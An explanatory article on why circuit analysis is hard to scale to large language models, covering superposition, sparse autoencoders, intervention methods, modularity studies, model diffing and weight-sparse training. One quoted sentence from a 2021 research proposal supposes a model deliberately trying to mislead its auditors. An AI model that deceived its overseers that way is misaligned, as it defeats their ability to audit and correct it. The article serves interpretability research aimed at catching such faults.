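# Scaling circuit analysis of neural networks: splitting circuits into modules and comparing models by their differences

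## Why does circuit analysis become so hard in very large models?

Circuit analysis explains a neural network's behaviour by tracing the computation inside it. It is part of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies the internal workings of networks. Developers design how a network learns, but nobody writes the steps that the trained network carries out, so researchers have to recover them from the network itself. They have done this for small pieces of some networks. The language models behind today's chatbots are many orders of magnitude larger than those pieces, and developers release new versions every few weeks. The two main proposals for making the work manageable are to look for larger parts of a network that a person could study as units, and to compare two networks and study only what differs between them.

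The main practical motive is safety. Chris Olah, who had led much of the early work on circuits, argued in a 2021 request for research proposals for the foundation Open Philanthropy that testing catches the faults developers anticipate but protects much less against unexpected ones. Software engineers deal with unexpected faults largely by reading code. A trained network has no readable code, only a very long list of numbers, which Olah compared to the assembly instructions of a complex program.

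### Neurons, features and circuits

A neural network consists of many simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its input numbers by stored weights, adds up the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. Its activation is $a = \sigma(w \cdot x + b)$, where $x$ is the input, $w$ the weights, $b$ the constant and $\sigma$ the nonlinear function. Training adjusts the weights and constants (together, the network's parameters) until the outputs are good enough. A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and outputs a probability for every possible next token. Its loss measures how badly it predicts the tokens that actually follow.

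Almost all current language models are transformers. At each token position a transformer holds a running vector, the residual stream, and every layer reads from this vector and adds to it. Within a layer, attention heads move information from one position to another, while a block of neurons processes each position separately:

$$h_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention output} + \text{neuron output}$$

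The stream after layer $\ell$ is therefore the token's initial vector plus everything the layers so far have added. This additive form lets researchers split a computation into the contributions of individual components, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's own processing, that the network represents. "This text is French" is a convenient example because researchers have looked for it with several tools. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) searched for this feature and more than a hundred others in seven Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They ran the models on European Parliament documents in various languages, averaged each neuron's activation over each text, and trained small classifiers to predict the language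 from as few neurons as possible. A single neuron was often enough, and when they recorded its activation token by token, it was active almost only on French.

The French neuron fires almost only on French text, but it also fires on French names in other texts. Gurnee and colleagues add that proving a neuron has a single meaning is extremely difficult. One would first have to define what counts as French and then search billions of tokens for exceptions. Random samples and summary statistics would miss a sufficiently rare second meaning.

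A circuit is a set of features or components, and the connections between them, that together carry out an identifiable computation. In a simplified French circuit, features for particular word endings and accented letters would feed the feature "this text is French", which would raise the probability of French words as the next token. Finding a circuit is a form of reverse engineering, which Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, divide into decomposing the network into parts, hypothesizing what the parts do, and testing the hypotheses. If a hypothesis fails, the researcher goes back and revises the description of the parts or the decomposition.

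### Superposition

The decomposition is already a problem, because most neurons respond less selectively than the French one. Gurnee and colleagues describe a neuron in an early layer of the 70-million-parameter model that activates on "factors" in the phrase "prime factors", on part of "International Coven", and on many other unrelated phrases. A common shortcut is to name a neuron after the texts that activate it most. In a run over 10 billion tokens, 16 of this neuron's top 20 examples were the letters "he" in German words beginning with "Schönhe", so the shortcut would mislabel it as a detector of one German word fragment.

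The leading explanation for why single neurons respond to several unrelated things is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has neurons, so features have to share neurons. This is possible because a space of many dimensions has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than it has axes. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of "social security", two tokens that mean something different together than apart. They found three neurons in one layer that all respond to the phrase. Each also responds to many other things, sometimes more strongly, but those things differ from neuron to neuron. The sum of the three activations separates "social security" almost perfectly from every other token combination they observed, so the network represents the feature even though no single neuron does. Superposition remains a hypothesis about large language models, as Barez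 and colleagues caution, and other work has shown that neurons with several meanings can arise even when features do not outnumber neurons.

Studying larger built-in components does not solve the problem. Sharkey and colleagues report that attention heads also mix several functions, that whole layers are too coarse a unit, and that some representations appear to extend over more than one layer.

### Sparse autoencoders, and how researchers test a part

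Many researchers have therefore given up neurons as the basic unit and use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to find better ones. An SAE is an auxiliary network that rewrites an activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. It computes

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

where $f$ has many more entries than $x$ and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training rewards the SAE for making the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ close to $x$ and penalises it for using many entries of $f$ at once. One entry of the dictionary is a latent, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, the direction that the latent adds when it is active, is its decoder vector. Much of the literature refers to latents as "features". The two words are worth keeping apart, since a latent is a product of the SAE's training and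 may or may not match something the model uses.

Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for French again, this time among latents. They used existing SAEs for three models (two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B) and sentences translated into ten languages. They scored each latent on each language by taking its mean activation on that language and subtracting its average over the other nine. For most languages, one or two latents scored far higher than the rest. These latents respond to context as well as vocabulary: a French noun activates the French latent less when Spanish words precede it. The latents still match human categories only loosely. In six layers of the smaller Gemma model, for example, the second-best French latent was also among the two best Spanish ones.

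High activation on French text is only a correlation. To find out whether the model uses a latent, researchers intervene. Ablation removes an activation and measures the damage. Deng and colleagues removed the part of the residual stream that lies along a latent's decoder vector,

$$x' = x - \hat{d}\,(\hat{d} \cdot x)$$

with $\hat{d}$ the decoder vector scaled to length one, and let the model carry on from $x'$. Removing the top two latents of a language raised the loss on that language much more than on the others. In some layers, removing both French latents together did more harm to French than the two separate removals added up, so a test of one latent at a time would have underrated them. *LangFIR* (2026) reports the same pattern in Llama 3.1 8B with one exception: ablating the English latents changed almost nothing in most layers, possibly because English is entangled with the model's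 general concepts.

Deleting an activation can put a network into a state that it never reaches in normal use, so any damage may come from the unusual state rather than from the loss of the activation. Patching avoids some of this problem by replacing the activation with one recorded on another real input. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) uses patching for that reason, following published recommendations. In the French example, one would run the model on an English sentence, replace an activation at one point with one from the French translation, and check whether the predicted next word becomes French.

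Steering, by contrast, adds a vector to a model's activations. Deng and colleagues used the difference between a model's mean activations on texts in two languages, and added it while the model continued a text. In the French trials with the smaller Gemma model, this switched the language of the continuation 92.6% of the time. Adding the vector over three layers, but only at tokens where the relevant language latents were active, raised the figure to 96.7% and did less harm to the model's handling of other languages. However, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports that steering a small Llama model with language latents could degrade the output's quality while shifting it to the target language.

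### What grows with scale

All of these tools work on one part at a time. The 2021 request for proposals describes how much the field had explained by then. The largest circuit anyone had reverse engineered, according to Olah, had about 50,000 parameters and detected curves in images. No non-trivial network was fully understood, and the best-understood one, an image classifier called InceptionV1, had about 30% of its neurons explained. The largest model in the Pythia experiments, which is small by current standards, has about 138,000 times as many parameters as the curve circuit.

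The gap contains three separate costs, and a method that lowers one of them may leave the others where they were.

The most obvious difficulty is the number of parts. The smallest Pythia model has about 12,000 neurons and the largest about 524,000. As the number grows, each part accounts for less. When Gurnee and colleagues set a French neuron to zero in the smallest model, the loss on French text rose by 8% on average; in the largest model, it rose by 0.2%. The larger model may have other neurons that do the same job, or it may have divided the job more finely; the experiment doesn't show which. Either way, understanding one neuron explains less of how the model handles French. Gurnee and colleagues propose that this kind of division is one effect of scale. A small model might have one neuron for text in capital letters, where a large one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants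 in program code and capitals used for shouting online. SAEs make the individual parts easier to read but increase their number, since the dictionary has to be much larger than the vector it describes. For large models, the dictionaries run to millions of latents.

Because every component writes to a shared residual stream, a neuron can influence any neuron in any later layer, so the number of possible connections grows roughly with the square of the number of neurons. With 44 times as many neurons, the largest Pythia model has about 1,900 times as many possible pairs. Most pairs will matter little, but researchers still have to find the ones that do. Superposition also makes each connection harder to interpret. Olah gives the example of an auditor who finds that a "female" neuron excites a "nurse" neuron and inhibits a "doctor" neuron, which looks like bias. If instead a "wheel/female/tree"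 neuron excites a "car/nurse/waterfall" neuron, the auditor can conclude very little. Networks can also compensate for damage, so an ablation can understate the role of the part it removes. Barez and colleagues note that most current methods recover the computation behind a single output token, whereas many of the behaviours people care about unfold over long stretches of text.

The remaining difficulty, which affects even small models, is having to repeat the analysis for each new model. Developers release successive generations, save intermediate versions during training, and fine-tune general-purpose base models by training them further for some purpose. An SAE usually covers one layer of one model. Barez and colleagues warn that an intervention that works in one model may fail in another, and that if networks share only their broad algorithms and not the detailed representations, a complete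 account of one network might not carry over to the next. If an analysis took a year, the developer could have replaced the model by then, and the findings might not apply to the new one.

### Two proposed economies

Olah proposed to address the first two problems by looking for structure larger than a circuit. Something similar had worked in the early layers of vision networks, where recognizing that many detectors are rotated or rescaled copies of one another had simplified circuits by a factor of up to fifty. A more ambitious hope was to find modules, groups of units more strongly tied to each other, by weights or by function, than to the rest of the network. If a network divides into modules, an auditor could identify the few that bear on safety and ignore the rest. The request for proposals includes an invented success story in which researchers find that social reasoning occupies 0.1%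 of a model, and adds, "If the model was deliberately trying to mislead us, it would turn up here." This would reduce the amount to audit by a factor of a thousand, but only if the boundary exists and no social reasoning takes place outside it. The second assumption is much harder to check.

The other way to reduce the work is to avoid repeating it for each new model, using an idea from software engineering. Anthropic compares auditing a new model from scratch to being given a million lines of code and told to find the security flaws. Programmers reviewing an update instead use a "diff" tool to list the lines that have changed, perhaps 50 of them, and review those. Model diffing applies this idea to neural networks, comparing two models directly to explain how they differ.

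Model diffing is older than most of the tools now used for it. A write-up in the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's interpretability researchers publish, traces the idea to 2018 and OpenAI's Clarity team, whose members were Gabriel Goh, Nick Cammarata, Chelsea Voss, Ludwig Schubert, Michael Petrov, Shan Carter and Olah. The writers make this attribution to the best of their knowledge, and several of their colleagues came from that team. Olah presented model diffing as a safety strategy at a workshop in Iceland in 2019. An outside account of the team's agenda from the same year described model diffing as a systematic way to find how models differ at the level of concepts, and suggested using it to follow a single model through its training.

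The difference between a fine-tuned model and its base model may be easier to understand than the whole model. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* points out that fine-tuning typically uses far less computation than the original training and makes more targeted changes. The Transformer Circuits Thread write-up cites several results suggesting that fine-tuned models largely keep the mechanisms of their base models, which would leave only a small set of changes to analyze.

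The analogy with code has limits. A text comparison shows exactly which lines of code changed, but fine-tuning can change every weight slightly, so a list of changed weights could be as long as the model. To get something short enough to review, researchers need to express the change in terms of features. Crosscoders, which are sparse dictionaries trained on both models at once, are one attempt to do this. A programmer who reads only the diff also relies on someone having reviewed the earlier version. Nobody has done that review for language models, and a comparison will not reveal a fault that both versions share.

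### An early doubt about the priority

In *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP*, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano agreed with nearly all of the 2021 request, but he wanted researchers to aim for an extremely detailed understanding of tiny parts of networks and mostly set scalability aside. He thought the field was held back by almost never understanding anything well, rather than by having good methods that scaled poorly. He called his remarks off the cuff and said he was not an expert in the area.

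Christiano's example was the curve circuit. Its discoverers had written a curve detector by hand and replaced the network's own with it. Setting the original neurons to zero lowered accuracy by 3.3%, and the handmade version recovered about half of that loss. Christiano considered replacement without loss of performance the right standard, and stronger evidence about neural networks than almost anything else then available. But he thought this result fell well short of that standard because the experiment was small enough for noise to matter, only about half the lost performance was recovered, and curves may be one of the easiest things in a network to explain. He would have had a newcomer fully explain curves before moving on to anything bigger.

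He gave two reasons not to fear the later step. In the worst case, he argued, one could automate the steps a person takes to understand a small piece, and this would probably take little enough compute to apply to the largest models. From each small success, researchers would also learn something about how networks are organised, and so about how to write a better algorithm. He said he would change his mind if researchers explained many small circuits but the work got no easier and nothing general emerged from it.

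Part of this has held up well. Software now does much of the tracing that people once did by hand, at least for one output at a time. The harder part of his position is his warning against moving to large models too early. He suggested that as models grow, their most interpretable parts become easier to understand, while the least interpretable parts, which in some sense should be the target, become harder. The French neuron is an easy case. It represents something people already have a word for, and researchers found it because they had labelled texts to search with. For the unanticipated faults that motivated the request for proposals, researchers have neither an existing word nor labelled texts.

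## Do neural networks form modules on their own?

Modules would shorten an audit only if networks develop them on their own and if they match jobs that an auditor cares about. These conditions are separate because researchers use the word "module" in two senses. A structural module is a group of neurons with strong connections to one another and weak connections to the rest of the network. A functional module is a part that does one job. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) uses the term "functional specialisation" when a function consistently recruits only part of a system, and "modularity" when the specialisation is very pronounced. Structural and functional modules might not match, just as sorting a company's employees by who emails whom might produce different groups from sorting them by what they work on.

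The early work, from about 2020 to 2023, mostly used image classifiers and small networks trained on artificial tasks. Its methods and controls are still useful, but its numbers come from networks very unlike today's language models.

### Grouping neurons by their connections

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, looked for structural modules by turning a trained network into a graph. Each neuron becomes a node, and each connection becomes an edge whose weight $A_{ij}$ is the absolute value of the network's own weight. An inhibiting connection therefore counts as much as an exciting one. They scored a division of the neurons into groups $X_1, \dots, X_k$ by its normalised cut, or n-cut:

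$$\text{n-cut}(X_1,\dots,X_k) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{W(X_i, \bar{X}_i)}{\mathrm{vol}(X_i)}$$

Here $W(X_i, \bar{X}_i)$ is the total weight of the edges that leave group $X_i$, and $\mathrm{vol}(X_i)$ is the sum of the edge weights at each of the group's neurons, so an edge inside the group counts twice, once at each end. A low n-cut means that most of the weight stays inside the groups.

For example, four neurons might be connected by edges a–b and c–d, each of weight 5, and b–c of weight 1. If they are divided into {a, b} and {c, d}, only the edge of weight 1 crosses the boundary. The edges at neuron a have a total weight of 5 and those at neuron b have a total of 6, so the group's total is 11, as is that of {c, d}. The n-cut is 1/11 + 1/11, or about 0.18. If they are divided into {a, c} and {b, d}, every edge crosses the boundary and each group's total is still 11, so the n-cut is 11/11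 + 11/11 = 2. Dividing the n-cut by the number of groups gives the average share of a group's weight that leaves it, which is 9% for the good division and 100% for the bad one.

No known practical algorithm always finds the best division of a large graph. Filan and colleagues used an approximation called spectral clustering, usually to divide the neurons into 12 groups. The method uses the graph's eigenvectors to give each neuron coordinates, so that strongly connected neurons tend to lie close together, and then groups neighbouring points.

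A low score proves little by itself, because the algorithm can use any unevenness in the weights to get one. The researchers therefore randomly shuffled the weights within each layer, clustered the shuffled network and repeated this 50 times, or 100 times for networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. If the trained network scores lower than its shuffled versions, the arrangement of the weights must be the cause, since the weights themselves are the same.

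| Network and training | n-cut | Mean n-cut after shuffling | Weight leaving a group, trained and shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, handwritten digits | 10.02 | 10.17 | 83.5%, 84.7% |
| The same, with dropout and pruning | 8.35 | 9.25 | 69.6%, 77.1% |
| Small convolutional, handwritten digits | 10.69 | 10.67 | 89.1%, 88.9% |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 7.80 | 8.21 | 65.0%, 68.4% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 4.13 | 4.19 | 34.4%, 34.9% |
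| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 2.91 | 2.94 | 24.2%, 24.5% |

Dropout means switching off random neurons during training, and pruning here means removing 90% of the connections near the end of training. The fully connected networks in the table, and similar ones trained on pictures of clothing, each scored lower than all 50 of their shuffled versions. All six ImageNet networks scored lower than at least 99 of their 100 shuffled versions. The small convolutional networks mostly did not, and a mid-sized one did so reliably only with both dropout and pruning.

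These differences are statistically reliable but often tiny. In the trained ResNet-50, the share of weight that leaves a group is half a percentage point lower than when the weights are randomly shuffled. Inception-V3 has the lowest score, but shuffling its weights barely changes that score, which Filan and colleagues attribute to the network's architecture. In VGG-16, about two thirds of a group's weight leads outside the group, so an auditor who read one group alone would miss most of its connections.

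It is also unclear whether the groups reflect a division of labour. Filan and colleagues trained networks on 60,000 images of random noise with random labels, which the networks failed to learn, and found no more clustering than in the shuffled versions. When they cut the set to 3,000 images and trained for longer, all ten networks trained without dropout memorised it and were more clustered than all of their shuffled versions. Clustering therefore seems to come with learning and not from the training procedure alone, but it appears even when networks learn arbitrary labels with no obvious subtasks. Tasks designed to have separable parts gave mixed results. Networks that had to add two digits shown side by side were more clustered, relative to their shuffles, than networks shown the same digit twice. The researchers expected networks trained on a mixture of digits and line drawings to have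 lower scores than networks trained on either alone, but the scores fell between the two.

### Do the groups do separate jobs?

Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, tested directly whether such groups have separate functions. They clustered the neurons of image classifiers in two ways, by weights and by correlations between their activations, and split each group by layer. They then compared each piece with 19 random sets of the same number of neurons from the same layer.

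In one test, the researchers lesioned a group by cutting all connections into and out of it. They measured how far accuracy fell, and whether it fell more for some classes of image than for others. In the other test, they used an algorithm to generate an image that excites the whole group as strongly as possible. If one image can strongly excite every neuron in a group, the neurons probably respond to related things.

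Unusually many groups were important for accuracy. The average group was more important than a random one in VGG-16, but slightly less important in the smaller ResNet-18. In most of the networks tested, the generated images excited the groups more strongly than random sets. But the groups did not specialise in particular classes, such as dogs or cars, and by the lesion measure they were often less class-specific than random sets. Connections therefore carry some information about which neurons work together, and clustering by weights did about as well as clustering by activations, which requires running the network on data. Hod and colleagues recommend using the method to find groups worth a closer look, and point out that it does not identify what a group does.

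*Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021) used a simple network whose structural modularity the researchers could set, and found that only extreme levels of it produced functional modularity. *Modularity in Deep Learning* (2023), a survey, summarises such work more favourably, saying that sparse connections between two communicating modules do lead to specialisation. Both descriptions can be true, but if functional modularity requires extreme structural modularity, it seems unlikely in networks that nobody designed to be modular, such as VGG-16, where groups send two thirds of their weight outside the group. Even in networks trained to be modular, separate parts need not acquire meaningful roles, according to *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026).

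### Starting from the job

Neurons may also be the wrong unit to cluster. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) argued that two computations can pass through the same neurons while using different weights. They proposed starting from a function and searching for the weights it needs. After training a network, they froze it and learned a mask of ones and zeros that keeps or deletes each weight. The mask's training rewarded good performance on one subtask and penalised keeping weights, so the remaining weights should be those the subtask requires. They could then invert the mask to delete exactly these weights and test what the rest of the network could still do.

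A modular network should use different weights for different functions and reuse the same weights when the same function comes up again. Networks trained to add or multiply two numbers did, to some extent, use different weights for the two operations. The masks for the two operations overlapped much less in the middle layers than near the input and output.

To test reuse, Csordás and colleagues trained networks to compute two sums, $a+b$ and $c+d$, with separate inputs and outputs for each. The networks learned addition twice, although one adding module could have served both sums. In an LSTM, a type of network that processes its input in steps, deleting the weights for the first sum reduced accuracy on that sum to 2% and left the second at 100%. They suggest that routing information from different places to a shared part is hard for standard networks because the same weights have to do both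 the routing and the computing. They found similar duplication in a test of whether networks can apply a known rule to new combinations of commands. An auditor who finds the part that does a job on one kind of input therefore can't assume that the same part does it on another.

Csordás and colleagues also used the masks to find weights in image classifiers that mattered almost exclusively for one class. When they removed the airplane weights, the classifier labelled airplanes as birds or ships, which also tend to appear against a blue background. Hod and colleagues found no such groups. The results may differ because Csordás and colleagues selected individual weights for their effect on a class, while Hod and colleagues' clustering did not consider classes.

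In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) applied masks to the steps within a single task. In one of their tasks, a network is given four images, each with two shapes. In three, one shape lies inside the other and touches it, and the network has to pick the image that breaks this rule. It could compute "inside" and "touching" separately and combine the answers, or it could learn the combination as one pattern. If it computes them separately, there should be a subnetwork that can compute "inside" but not "touching", and deleting it should damage the network's ability to compute "inside" much more than its ability to compute "touching".

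In ResNet-50 and BERT-Small, a small language model, the results mostly pointed towards separate subnetworks, but they were not uniform. When the rule combined touching with the number of shapes, "touching" had a small subnetwork of its own, while "number" appeared to be spread more widely. Lepori and colleagues also ran the search on networks with random weights. This control is essential because learning a mask is a form of training and can assemble a working subnetwork from weights that the network never used for that purpose. All but three of the reported patterns differed significantly from those in random networks. Starting from a pretrained model made the subnetworks more clearly separate in the language tasks but not in the vision tasks.

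Lepori and colleagues acknowledge that masks can only find subtasks the researcher has thought of in advance. Masks therefore offer little help with unanticipated faults.

### Branches and feature families

Researchers found patterns in vision networks by tracing circuits by hand. Olah divides these patterns into motifs, which are small and recur within a network, and structural phenomena, which concern the organisation of the whole network.

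The main structural example is branch specialisation. Some vision networks have branches, which are parallel stretches of layers that exchange no information until they merge. Voss and colleagues found in 2021 that similar neurons collect in the same branch during training, according to Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*. This result applies only to networks built with branches, and it does not hold in later layers. A small experiment at the end of the 2021 work is more relevant to ordinary networks. It suggested that neurons in a network without branches are implicitly organised in the same way, and along several dimensions instead of being divided in two. Olah found this more satisfying than the main result because it would let researchers map related features from the weights alone.

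Researchers can also save work by grouping features into families. A family is a set of features that differ in one variable, such as detectors for the same edge at different angles. The connections between two families often follow the same variable. In this motif, called equivariance, rotating the input and output features by the same angle only rotates the connection between them. Suppose that two families each contain 12 orientations. There are 144 connections between them, but if each depends only on the difference between the two angles, a researcher has to understand only 12. These savings can become large when combined over several variables. Equivariance accounts for the fiftyfold simplification that Olah cites for early vision.

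Nobody has shown a comparable simplification for language models. Olah mentions neurons that respond to a particular token in a particular language, which would form a family with two variables, and speculates about families of features for famous people or emotions. These examples hint that families exist, but they do not establish that the circuits between them simplify in the same way, and it is not obvious what would correspond to rotation for emotions.

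Superposition would make such structure hard to see in language models even if it existed. If a neuron serves both a feature for French text and a feature for chemical formulas, its connections to other French neurons and to other chemistry neurons all end at the same node of the graph. A clustering algorithm then has to merge the two groups or separate one of them from a neuron it uses. Olah adds that a network does best to combine features that are far apart, because they interfere least with each other. Superposition would then tie together the features that an auditor would most like to separate. He expects the organisation to reappear once researchers can undo superposition, which is one reason to group the latents of sparse dictionaries instead of neurons.

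### Tests in language models

Recent experiments suggest that neurons and attention heads in language models can be divided into modules better than this argument implies. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) looked at the 144 attention heads of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. It linked two heads if the analysis had selected at least one of three communication channels between them. This connected 133 of the heads in one graph, which a standard algorithm split into five groups of 19 to 38 heads. The split had a modularity score of 0.283. This score compares the weight inside the groups with the weight expected from each node's total and, unlike n-cut, is higher for better divisions. Random graphs can also score well above zero after an algorithm has searched for the best split, so 0.283 is weak evidence. The grouping of GPT-2's five induction heads, which continue a sequence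 by copying what followed it earlier in the text, is stronger evidence, because they landed in the same group in all ten runs of the algorithm.

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest test for functional modules. Han and colleagues cite earlier work by AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), who used a method from neuroscience to locate language-selective neurons and showed that language tasks depend on them, but had mixed results with reasoning. Han and colleagues tested six models, with 24 billion to 123 billion parameters, on 46 tasks from four domains that rely on different networks in the human brain: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning.

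Each task consists of pairs of inputs that are almost identical but have different correct answers, such as "86 + 15" and "86 + 16". For every neuron, the researchers estimated how much the preference for one answer over the other would change if they patched in the neuron's activation from the other input:

$$\text{importance} \approx (a_{\text{alternative}} - a_{\text{original}}) \cdot \frac{\partial\,(\text{score of one answer} - \text{score of the other})}{\partial a}$$

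This shortcut, called attribution patching, covers all neurons at once instead of requiring a separate run for each. Han and colleagues kept the top 0.1% of neurons for each task and compared the sets. The average overlap was 12.9% between tasks in the same domain and 3.0% between tasks in different domains. An algorithm that grouped the tasks by overlap nearly reproduced the four domains.

Because the shortcut is only an approximation, they also actually replaced the activations of the top neurons for one task with those from the alternative inputs, then tested the model on another task. Accuracy fell by 25.9% on average if the second task belonged to the same domain and by 2.5% if it did not. The neurons for all four domains are concentrated in the same middle and late layers, so the domains are not separated by location in the network.

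Tasks in a domain share vocabulary as well as reasoning, so the overlap might only reflect similar words. To check this, Han and colleagues repeated the analysis on GPT-2, which cannot do the reasoning tasks. They found that language tasks separated from the rest, but the three kinds of reasoning did not separate from each other. This suggests that similar words alone do not explain the overlap. GPT-2 is also much smaller than the other models, so the comparison does not isolate reasoning ability, but separate controls for prompt similarity support the same conclusion.

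It is unclear how much this would help an auditor. Han and colleagues chose to examine the top 0.1% of neurons for each task (they also tried thresholds from 0.05% to 5%), so the match with Olah's invented success story, in which social reasoning occupied 0.1% of a model, isn't evidence that social reasoning fits in that share. The effect was also weakest for social reasoning. Disabling the top neurons for one social task lowered accuracy on other social tasks by 7.9%, compared with 32.0% in the equivalent test for formal reasoning, so most of the ability to do the other social tasks survived. The study also grouped neurons by function without using the weights between them, which leaves open whether these groups could be found from the network's structure.

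Like the mask experiments, this design depends on tasks that people have chosen. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* by running Llama 3.1 8B on ten million ordinary prompts and recording the five neurons in each layer with the most estimated influence on the next token. They built a graph like Filan and colleagues', except that an edge joins two neurons that were influential on the same prompts more often than their individual frequencies would predict. A clustering algorithm, run at six levels of coarseness, divided this graph into thousands of candidate groups, which they call communities.

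They tested the communities on ten million other prompts. A community counts as necessary on a prompt if deleting its neurons in a chosen set of layers changes the prediction substantially. It counts as sufficient if the model still makes the prediction when everything else in the neuron blocks of those layers is deleted, apart from a few neurons that are influential on more than 20% of prompts. They also checked that those layers matter for the prediction at all, since any group would look sufficient in layers the model doesn't need.

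One community of six neurons in six layers makes the model follow "an" with a word that begins with a vowel. On random prompts ending in "an", the model's preferred next word had an average probability of 0.57, and deleting the six neurons changed that probability by 0.42 on average. Deleting all but ten of the 86,016 neurons in those layers, keeping these six and four of the generally influential ones, changed it by only 0.08. Deleting any one of the six did almost nothing, because the others could compensate for its loss.

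Other communities choose between "is" and "are" after "there", close brackets, copy a file name from earlier in the text, or multiply. Deleting the multiplication community made the model complete "799 = 17 x" with 43 instead of 47. The same community supports explicit multiplication, prime factors and the conversion of kilometres to miles, which is some evidence against the pattern that Csordás and colleagues found.

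These parts are much smaller than the modules that Olah had in mind. Most have fewer than ten neurons in two or three layers and deal with particular tokens or common phrases. Olah's imagined social-reasoning module, at 0.1% of the neurons, would have about 460 in this model. Shilov and colleagues kept only communities of up to 128 neurons, so their method could not have returned such a module in one piece. The communities are also not self-contained, since the attention heads and all the other layers continue to work normally during the sufficiency test.

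Even by the most lenient standard, which requires a community to account for the contribution of only one layer, the method partly explains 10.3% of the test prompts. Requiring at least twelve layers reduces this to 3.3%. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the rest may be unexplained because their search missed communities or because the computations are not concentrated in a few neurons. A better search could find missed communities, but computations spread across many neurons would require different units of analysis.

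## Can a network be trained or taken apart so that its parts separate?

Networks trained in the ordinary way are only weakly modular, at least when researchers look for modules among neurons and connections. Developers could change the training so that the parts separate, or researchers could look for a better way to divide up the weights of a trained network.

An early attempt to train a network so that its parts separate was brain-inspired modular training, which Ziming Liu, Eric Gan and Max Tegmark proposed in 2023. Long connections in a brain use space and energy, which favours placing neurons that work together close to each other. The method gives each artificial neuron a position in space and adds a penalty to the training loss that grows with the size of each weight and the length of its connection. It also swaps the positions of neurons during training if this shortens the connections.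 A network trained to compute two unrelated formulas split into two visibly separate parts. However, the networks were small and the tasks were simple, such as computing formulas and recognising handwritten digits.

### Training with almost all weights at zero

Later work at OpenAI limited the number of connections directly, without using geometry. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers on Python code while holding most of their weights at zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. In an ordinary, dense transformer, nearly all weights are nonzero, so a neuron can read from every entry, or channel, of the residual stream, and the model can easily spread a concept over many channels. A neuron with only a few connections cannot read a concept spread that widely.

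Training starts with a dense network. After every update, the procedure keeps the largest entries of each weight matrix and sets the rest to zero. The share it keeps shrinks gradually to the target. The optimiser still computes an update for every weight, including those at zero, so a deleted connection can return if its weight becomes large enough. Training also holds about three quarters of the activations at zero.

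To find out whether this made circuits simpler, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model has to choose between two continuations. In one, it has to close a string with a single or a double quote, depending on how the string began. For each task they searched for the smallest part of the network that could do it. The nodes of such a circuit are single neurons and single channels, and its edges are the nonzero weights between them. As in the mask experiments of Csordás and colleagues, the search learns what to keep, but here each node has a switch $m_i$ that is either 1 or 0:

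$$x_i \;\mapsto\; m_i\,x_i + (1-m_i)\,\bar{x}_i$$

A node that is switched off is fixed at its average activation $\bar{x}_i$ over the training data, whatever the input. The search minimises the task loss together with the number of nodes left on. Gao and colleagues compared a sparse model with a dense one that predicted code equally well overall. At any given task loss, the sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller. Ablating only a circuit's nodes severely damaged performance on the task.

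A small circuit could still be unreadable, so the researchers also worked out three simple-looking circuits by hand, spending about a day on each. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In an early layer, one neuron responds to any opening quote, and another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening quote and the second to copy its type to the end of the string. The neurons and attention channels in this circuit have 41 connections in total, so a person who came across them without knowing the task would have only 32 to consider besides the circuit's own 9.

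The circuit for closing nested lists is less isolated. Its six main channels have 283 connections, and components that the description leaves out add another 1,217. Gao and colleagues think the circuit would be difficult to trace without data from the task. An auditor looking for an unanticipated fault would not have such data.

Still, there is good evidence that the researchers understood the nested-list circuit. The model estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text and comparing the average with a threshold. If it works this way, unmatched brackets in an earlier comment should make the model close a flat list with two brackets, and a very long nested list should dilute the average until the model closes it with one. Both predictions were correct. Similarly capable dense models also made the long-list mistake, which suggests that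 sparse training does not cause it. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) analyzes single weights and reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero ones can be explained individually, which was not true of the dense models used for comparison.

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as equally capable dense models, both to train and to run. At a fixed size, a sparser model has smaller circuits but predicts text less well. Making the model wider without adding nonzero weights shrinks the circuits and improves prediction, but keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters is still difficult. On more complex tasks, concepts were still spread over several nodes that also did other things.

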